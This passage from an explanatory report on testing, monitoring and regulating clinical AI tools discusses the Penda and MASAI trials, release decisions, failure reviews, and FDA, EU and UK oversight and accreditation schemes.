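| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool looks worse overall because three-quarters of its patients attended clinic A, where more treatments fail whether or not clinicians use the tool. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes it.

The Penda trial had the same kind of imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Clinics had only six or seven clinical officers on average, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The paper does not give the failure rate for each clinic, so this explanation fits the figures but is unconfirmed.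 A few clinicians with many patients and unusual results could have had a similar effect.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool. But the adjusted figure's range includes the possibility of no effect, so it does not establish that the raw figures hid a benefit. Future trials can reduce the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic.

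### Better notes and patients' recovery

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. Part of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes.

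Even a real improvement in care may have little effect within two weeks. Most patients in primary care recover from a cough or a stomach upset whatever the clinician prescribes, and about 98% of those in the trial had no treatment failure. Some of the tool's most useful catches, such as spotting an overlooked anaemia, may take months to improve a patient's health. Recovery also depends on things outside the clinic, including whether patients take their medicine.

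Suppose the tool cuts treatment errors from 55% to 48% of visits, and one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. Failures would then fall by 0.14 percentage points, from 2% to 1.86%. A trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more after allowing for the similarity of patients who share a clinician. The Penda trial had enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Outside academics calculated that a trial of deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients, and the Penda researchers decided not to extend their trial.

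The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial gave clinicians no extra encouragement to follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult and may have remembered what they learned from it.

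The model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower with the tool. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also left out costs such as integration and support, so the saving is promising but does not yet justify buying the tool.

### A trial with a clearer benefit

The Swedish MASAI trial tested software with a narrower task, scoring mammograms for cancer risk. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. In the trial, software scored the images of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A similar number of women had the usual double reading.

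The planned early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the aim at that stage was to check that detection had not fallen. For the whole trial, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly.

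Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. A stronger test of the software is to count interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as those diagnosed between a normal screening and the next scheduled one. If the software finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, according to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This was a non-inferiority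 trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin. It was not, so the trial supports replacing most second readings with the software. Headlines that the software "cuts" interval cancers overstate the evidence, and the trial does not show whether fewer women will die.

MASAI had some advantages over the Penda trial. It randomised individual women and had about 11 times as many participants. The software changed a single decision, how many radiologists read an image, and the researchers could measure the direct result. AI Consult advised on conditions ranging from rashes to high blood pressure, so its effects were harder to measure with any single outcome.

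The MASAI results also come from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. Before treating this as an improvement, a clinic that updates should check how many healthy women also get the top score, because a second radiologist has to read each of their mammograms.

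### The release decision

Once the results are in, the hospital compares them with the pass marks it set at the start. It has four options:

| Decision | Grounds | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Release | It meets every pass mark in its intended setting | Use in all emergency departments with the tested machines |
| Restrict | It passes only for some patients, users or hours | Day shifts only, until a radiologist can read night images within six hours |
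| Retest | The result is inconclusive, or the product has changed | It found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, so the 95% range still includes the 85% minimum |
| Reject | It fails a pass mark and no control solves the problem | It labels completely collapsed lungs as routine, and doctors act on the label |

A restriction on who the software is used for works only if the hospital can enforce it. For example, a rule against using it on children needs an age check that blocks their images, because busy staff may overlook a line in the manual.

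The manufacturer decides whether to sell a product, and the hospital decides whether to use it. The people who championed the purchase should not make the hospital's decision alone. Mui and colleagues recommend that the body reviewing AI failures be independent of the developers and of any dealings with the vendor, and the same principle suits the release decision. At Penda these roles overlapped. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of the trial's researchers held stock options in the company and that OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. To guard against bias, the trial had an outside safety board and independent physicians who judged the outcomes. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product fell outside its remit.

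The evidence on AI Consult supports continued use at Penda with close monitoring, because notes improved, nobody traced an injury to the tool, and it costs little to run. The evidence does not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. A rural public clinic with fewer drugs and laboratory tests would need to test the tool again, since Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. Penda would also need to retest if it replaced GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, with a newer one.

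### Stopping and monitoring

Before release, the hospital names the people who can switch the system off at any hour and tests that the switch works. Staff also need a way to work without the system. When the X-ray software is off, for example, the reading list returns to order of arrival. A faulty switch can wrongly leave a system on or off. During the Penda trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The error contributed to 45 breaches of the trial's rules before staff corrected it. After a shutdown, the system should come back into use only once the team has found the cause and repeated the test that should have detected the problem.

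*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, advises British hospitals to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports to the clinical director. It divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the software as intended), process (whether the software receives every image and returns results promptly) and product (whether it finds what it should). Hospitals also need a list of their software with the current version and its installation date. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required such a list for software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation.

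The invented hospital group sees about 83 collapsed lungs a month, so at a sensitivity of 0.90 the software should miss about eight. If the group investigates whenever the software misses 15 or more in a month, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. If sensitivity falls to 0.80, this rule has about a 70% chance of detecting the change in the first month and more than a 90% chance within two months. As in a silent trial, a small hospital would have to wait much longer or pool its results with others.

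Overall figures can miss a problem or suggest one that does not exist. El Arab and colleagues cite one study in which important changes in the data caused no obvious drop in average performance, and another in which calibration worsened while the ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. They also describe a feedback loop in which successful treatment can make a correct warning look false, as with the sepsis alarms. A model retrained on such records may learn to give low scores to the patients who most need help. To avoid this, the monitoring team has to record which warnings staff acted on and account for that before anyone retrains the model.

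The college asks for extra vigilance after any change to the model, the scanners or the image-processing software. The simplest precaution is to keep a fixed set of test cases, run the model on them before and after each update, and review every case it labels differently. If a vendor hosts a language model, its contract with the hospital should require notice of updates, because otherwise the hospital may not know when to run the test.

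### Reviewing individual failures

Somebody also has to find out why a particular patient received bad advice. Mui and colleagues model their answer on the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Their proposal, AI Morbidity and Mortality, has five steps:

1. A clinician, an audit or the monitoring system identifies an error or near miss.
2. The clinician records the tool, the situation, the input, the output, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next.
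3. Investigators save the logs, the model version and what the user saw on the screen.
4. A group that includes clinicians, pharmacists and informatics staff reviews the case.
5. The group assigns each correction to a named person, with a deadline and a follow-up.

One example concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. A new patient's pill bottle says to take it daily, and her old records do not state how often. A language model recommends a refill at the daily dose, which could kill her.

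The group classifies the case in four parts. The trigger is the incomplete record and the wrong label on the bottle. The mechanism is that the model accepts the label without recognising a well-known danger. The effect on care is an unsafe prescription if the doctor agrees. The correction is an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, plus a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. The automatic check works the same way whichever model the hospital uses, while telling doctors to be more careful would leave the cause in place.

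Mui and colleagues also want near misses reviewed, which gives a hospital more to learn from than injuries alone. If investigators cannot recover the input or the model version, the group still reviews the case and treats the missing record as a fault to correct.

The evidence for the method is thin. Two reviewers classified the five example cases and agreed on all 20 judgements, but both had helped to write the proposal, and the cases were constructed to illustrate it. Nobody has yet tested whether such reviews prevent repeat failures. The reviews also depend on a clinician noticing that the software played a part, so an omission that nobody spots will never be reviewed. A hospital can partly make up for this by also reviewing a random sample of cases each month, whether or not anyone complained about them.

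## Independent checking by regulators, accreditors and outside testers

Developers of clinical AI systems usually choose the test data, the threshold and the results they publish, and they lose money if the system fails. Even honest developers can err in their own favour. The sepsis model made by Epic did much worse in the Michigan team's independent test than in Epic's own, and a separate panel found harmful advice from AI Consult where Penda's quality team had found none.

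### What an outside checker needs

Outside testers need the version that hospitals will use, with its real instructions and threshold. Without it, they have to test a substitute. The researchers in Australia could not get ChatGPT Health, so they tested six other models.

They also need test cases that the developer has never seen, because a model can memorise published ones, as the NOHARM experiment with MedGemma showed. For a classifier, the tester should choose the hospitals that supply these cases, since a developer could pick sites whose machines and patients suit the model.

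A tester who needs the vendor's permission to publish will mostly publish favourable results. Suppose five hospitals measure AUROCs of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78 for the same product. The average is 0.70, but if the vendor can block any result below 0.70, readers will see only the top three, which average 0.74.

The tester should have no stake in the result. A laboratory that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient, even if it charges the same fee for a pass and a fail. A regulator or a group of hospitals can reduce this pressure by choosing the laboratory instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

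### FDA clearance

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device. The FDA reviews most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. A device with no earlier equivalent needs a different review, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

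The maker of the invented X-ray software would look for an earlier product that flags collapsed lungs, then submit the software's sensitivity and specificity on stored images. It would not normally have to show that patients do better with the software. FDA staff review the maker's results and can ask for more, but they do not usually run the model on their own test images.

Comparing a new product with an earlier one can also let standards slip. If reviewers allow each product to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth successor to a product with 90% sensitivity could have only 80%. Reviewers can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum sensitivity.

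### Software outside FDA review

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software cannot qualify if it analyses medical images or signals. According to CITI Program, the other criteria are that the software works from medical information such as patient records and trusted references, supports the clinician's decision without driving it, and lets the clinician understand the reasons for its advice.

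The FDA relaxed its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA issued this guidance and a companion document on wellness products without asking for public comment. The FDA commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation, though neither specifically mentions AI. The next day, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

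Applied to some invented products, the rules probably work out as follows:

| Product | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| An hourly sepsis alert | Probably a device | Nurses have to act on it quickly |
| A language model that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the guideline it used | May be exempt | The doctor can check the reasons |
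| An app that tells parents whether a rash needs hospital care | Generally a device | The exemption covers advice to clinicians, not to patients |
| A general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis | May fall outside review | Its stated use is not medical |

The app and the chatbot could give the same parent the same answer, but the FDA's authority depends on what a product is for, and the maker's own claims are the main evidence of that. A disclaimer is not always enough to avoid review. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to disease, time-critical use or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even lower-risk software under review.

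The exemption for doctors' tools is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons will notice a mistake. The CORA experiment is evidence against relying on this, because physicians often gave up a right answer when CORA's wrong advice seemed to have a supporting source. A hospital that buys an exempt product should therefore ask for the results of a test with planted errors, since no regulator will have required one.

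### The analysis of 1,357 cleared devices

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, often with small groups of similar patients.

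Lunde took the devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then searched for them in the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and in PubMed, an index of medical papers. This method could miss trials registered only in other countries, papers that describe an algorithm without using its commercial name, and products renamed after an acquisition. It would also miss silent trials that hospitals never registered or published.

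The number of cleared devices is also a questionable denominator. The FDA lists each clearance separately, so several versions of one product can count as several devices, even though a single trial might provide evidence for all of them. Some devices only sharpen an image or measure an organ, so a trial of their effect on deaths would make little sense.

These problems are unlikely to overturn the main result. Even if the search found only one in ten of the devices with studies of patient outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2.2% of the total. Many of the other devices will have been through accuracy tests on stored data, which can be enough to reject a bad product, but their makers mostly lack evidence that patients benefit.

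Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the practical difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and the FDA's reliance on comparing new devices with earlier ones. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often allows a product to be sold in other countries. A low-income country may then import a product that nobody has tested on its patients, and have few ways to notice if it fails.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

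The EU's medical device rules require most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the maker's clinical evidence, risk management and quality system.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside assessment. The maker must then manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which the Act does not define numerically.

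Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers last updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendment, which gives most of these dates:

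| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to say which AI Act duties it will limit because device rules already give equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on plans for monitoring products after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems |
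| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices |

The device rules still apply during the two years before August 2028, when the notified body will start checking the AI Act's requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment. It will then also have some of the access that an outside tester needs. The Act entitles it to the maker's training and test data, requires it to run its own tests if the maker's are unsatisfactory, and lets it examine the trained model as a last resort.

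Two other changes affect the tests in earlier steps. Makers of medical devices will be able to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale under the Act's procedure, which applies alongside the existing rules on clinical studies. They may also process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, if they cannot detect bias any other way and they protect the data and delete it afterwards. Without data on ethnicity, a team cannot compare a model's sensitivity between ethnic groups.

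The overlap between the two laws is still in dispute. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which few of its rules apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The 2026 amendment made that change for machinery but not for medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, had wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the device rules. The TÜV association, whose members are paid to test products, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of the device rules could still take medical devices out of the Act.

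That reform would also relax the classification of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Without a fixed renewal date, a product's next full review would depend more on somebody reporting a problem. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December 2026. National governments must also agree, so makers should plan for August 2028 while recognising that their duties may change.

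### The UK's AI Airlock

Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations on medical devices, while Great Britain still uses rules derived from older EU directives. The MHRA acknowledges that these rules suit products that do not change and always give the same output for the same input. It set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where the rules fail for AI. Companies test their products in simulations or real settings under the regulator's supervision, but taking part does not authorise them to sell those products. Regulators, clinicians and technical experts discuss the results.

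The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. Besides TORTUS and Octopath, the seven included a weight-loss chatbot from the company Numan, a tool for detecting genetic eye disease and NHS England's software for summarising hospital stays. The phase examined when wellness advice from a chatbot like Numan's becomes medical advice that needs regulation, and when software like TORTUS's, which writes up consultations, begins to influence the diagnosis. Software that adds a diagnostic code the doctor never mentioned may already be doing so.

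MHRA found problems with guardrails and human checking, and also found that controlled tests did not adequately reproduce real use. It recommends that makers plan their monitoring before release and base their limits on changes that matter to patients. It also wants clearer guidance on intended use, on measuring the performance of AI laboratory tests and on which updates need a new review.

The programme found a gap that the MHRA cannot close alone, because it has no authority over products that do not count as medical devices. These products can still injure patients, for example if a summary leaves out a drug allergy. The MHRA therefore suggests that developers, hospitals and professional bodies agree on who is responsible for them.

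Seven selected volunteers cannot show how common these problems are. An outside evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme but wanted its lessons turned into clearer rules. A third phase is funded for three years from April 2026. A national commission was due to recommend a new regulatory framework by the end of the year.

### Retesting after updates

A clearance or certificate applies to the product the regulator reviewed. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If an update passes the tests in the plan, the maker can release it without another review.

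The maker of the X-ray software might plan to retrain its model for a third type of X-ray machine. The plan could require a test on 400 images of collapsed lungs and 4,000 other images, all from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the same pass marks as before. Extending the software to children would need a new submission because it would change the intended use.

A plan like this can fail if the maker keeps using the same test images. Suppose the true sensitivity of every candidate update is 0.85, so each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries ten candidates and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). An outside body could hold the images, limit the number of attempts and report only whether each update passed.

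Equipment updates can be as disruptive as changes to the model. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) set out the views of an expert group convened by the MHRA. They cite a breast screening study in which a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images and tripled the rate at which the AI system recalled women for further tests. In a clinic screening 10,000 women, a rise from 3% to 9%, for example, would mean recalling 600 more women.

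The model had not changed, so its maker's change plan would not have required a retest. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of old images would also have missed the problem, because those images predated the equipment's update. After any change to a scanner, a hospital needs to test the model on new images too.

Rotalinti and colleagues list ways to detect such changes in the inputs without waiting for diagnoses. One is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares a measurement, such as the average brightness of an image, before and after the change:

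D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of old and new images with a brightness of x or less. If 20% of old images and 55% of new ones fall below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.35. With 10,000 images in each group, a D of 0.02 is statistically significant, although such a small shift may not change any labels. The expert group therefore recommends judging a change by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. A hospital can use D to decide when to re-read a sample of images, then use the errors in that sample to decide whether to switch the software off.

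### Accreditation and other assurance schemes

Outside bodies can also check the hospitals that use AI. On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, announced an accreditation programme for imaging departments. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) says the programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at how a department chooses and governs its software, protects data, trains staff, tests each product locally before use and monitors it afterwards. The programme will cover some software that the FDA does not regulate, so it could fill part of the gap in oversight of exempt products.

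The American College of Radiology's AI accreditation program replaces a looser scheme, launched two years earlier, in which departments attested to their own compliance (American College of Radiology, 2024). At the time, the head of the college's informatics commission said that even FDA-cleared products need local testing (*Radiologists look to vet AI tools*, Becker's Hospital Review). Formal accreditation depends on outside reviewers, and the college needs enough people with the right expertise (*American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*, Radiology Business).

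In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organisations ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use, protect their data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially and train staff. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a minimum accuracy for any product.

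ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, plans work that comes closer to testing the products. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has received the first ones.

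| Check | Subject | Does the checker test the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Product | Not usually; it reviews the maker's results |
| EU notified body | Product and maker's procedures | From August 2028, if the maker's tests are unsatisfactory |
| ACR accreditation | Hospital's procedures | No; the hospital does its own local test |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospital's procedures | No |
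| ECRI's work for the FDA | Product in use | The method is still in development |

A hospital could meet every procedural requirement and still use an inaccurate model. If its local test includes 20 collapsed lungs and the software finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so the test is too small to show how well the software works, even if it is fully documented. Accreditors could ask how many sick patients each local test included and what the hospital did when a product failed. If a department has tested 30 products and rejected none, it may be choosing products well or its test may be too easy.

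Procedures still matter, because a good model can fail in a badly run department. Schabacker advises buyers to decide in advance who can override a device, who can suspend it and who decides that it is safe to use again. He also questions the value of a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray when nobody measures how many errors this catches. An accreditor doesn't need access to the model to check whether anyone measures it.

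### More testing before release, or faster release with surveillance

Lunde wants makers to show a lasting benefit to patients, and argues that FDA clearance alone should not count as readiness for use. Paragon Health Institute accepts that testing before release is necessary but opposes expanding it, arguing that some failures appear only after months of use and that delay keeps useful products from patients.

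The institute would concentrate surveillance on products that are unpredictable and capable of serious harm. Products that change as they process new data would undergo their original tests again, often at first and less often if the results stayed stable. For products whose design makes their output vary, such as language models, hospitals would record errors and safety events and pool summary figures in a shared registry, without exchanging patients' records. Participation would be voluntary, and the institute expects makers to join because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

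The choice between waiting and releasing early depends on quantities that people can try to estimate. Let p be the chance that a product has a serious fault that further testing would find, h the number of injuries per month that the faulty product would cause, and t the number of months before surveillance stopped it. Let b be the number of injuries per month that a sound product would prevent, and d the delay in months. Further testing prevents more injuries than it causes if

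p × h × t > (1 − p) × b × d

Suppose p is 10%, h is 10, b is 2, and a silent trial would delay release by five months. The delay leads to nine injuries on average (0.9 × 2 × 5). If surveillance would stop a faulty product within four months, early release leads to an average of four (0.1 × 10 × 4), so the hospital should not wait. If surveillance would take a year, early release leads to an average of 12, and the silent trial is worth the delay.

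Paragon's case therefore depends on fast surveillance, and there is little sign of it yet. The Michigan results appeared three years after Epic released its original sepsis model. The FDA is short of resources for surveillance, and ECRI's project has no public timetable. Until a working registry exists, products released early will be only weakly monitored.

Paragon also defines unpredictability too narrowly, as different outputs from identical inputs. The kidney model in Toronto would have counted as predictable, because repeating its original test would have given the same good result even though the model failed on current patients. Paragon's plan does allow hospitals to add tests on their own data, and a shared registry might have shown that one hospital had unusually poor results. But surveillance under the plan would focus first on models with variable output, so a fixed model would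 be a low priority.

Some tests delay release much more than others. A developer can run external validation and stress tests on stored data while it prepares for release, but a silent trial may take months and a randomised trial can take years. Paragon's argument about delay is therefore strongest against requiring a randomised trial for every product, and weak against requiring the quicker tests.

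A badly designed rule could hurt small hospitals the most. A hospital that takes 5,000 X-rays a year sees too few collapsed lungs to measure the software's sensitivity precisely on its own. Paragon warns that expensive requirements would widen the advantage of rich health systems. But patients at small hospitals aren't much better off if those hospitals have to rely on the maker's figures.

An outside laboratory could measure accuracy once on a large, private and varied set of cases. Each small hospital could then run a shorter check on a few hundred recent images, to confirm that they arrive in the right format and that the software labels all of them and flags a plausible share. The short check could not measure sensitivity precisely, but it would have caught Toronto's model, which flagged every patient.

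Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of such laboratories in 2023, but the large academic hospitals best equipped to join also develop AI and could end up judging their competitors. Paragon suggests that companies supplying electronic health records could run its registry, since they already hold the data. Epic, one of those companies, would then be monitoring the performance of its own sepsis model.

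Commercial interests also affect the arguments about the rules. MedTech Europe's members would save money if fewer duties applied, while the TÜV association's members earn money from testing. These interests are a reason to ask for the evidence behind each side's arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong. An outside tester can make its work easier to trust by disclosing who paid for it, setting its methods and pass marks in advance, and publishing every result, including those for products that failed.
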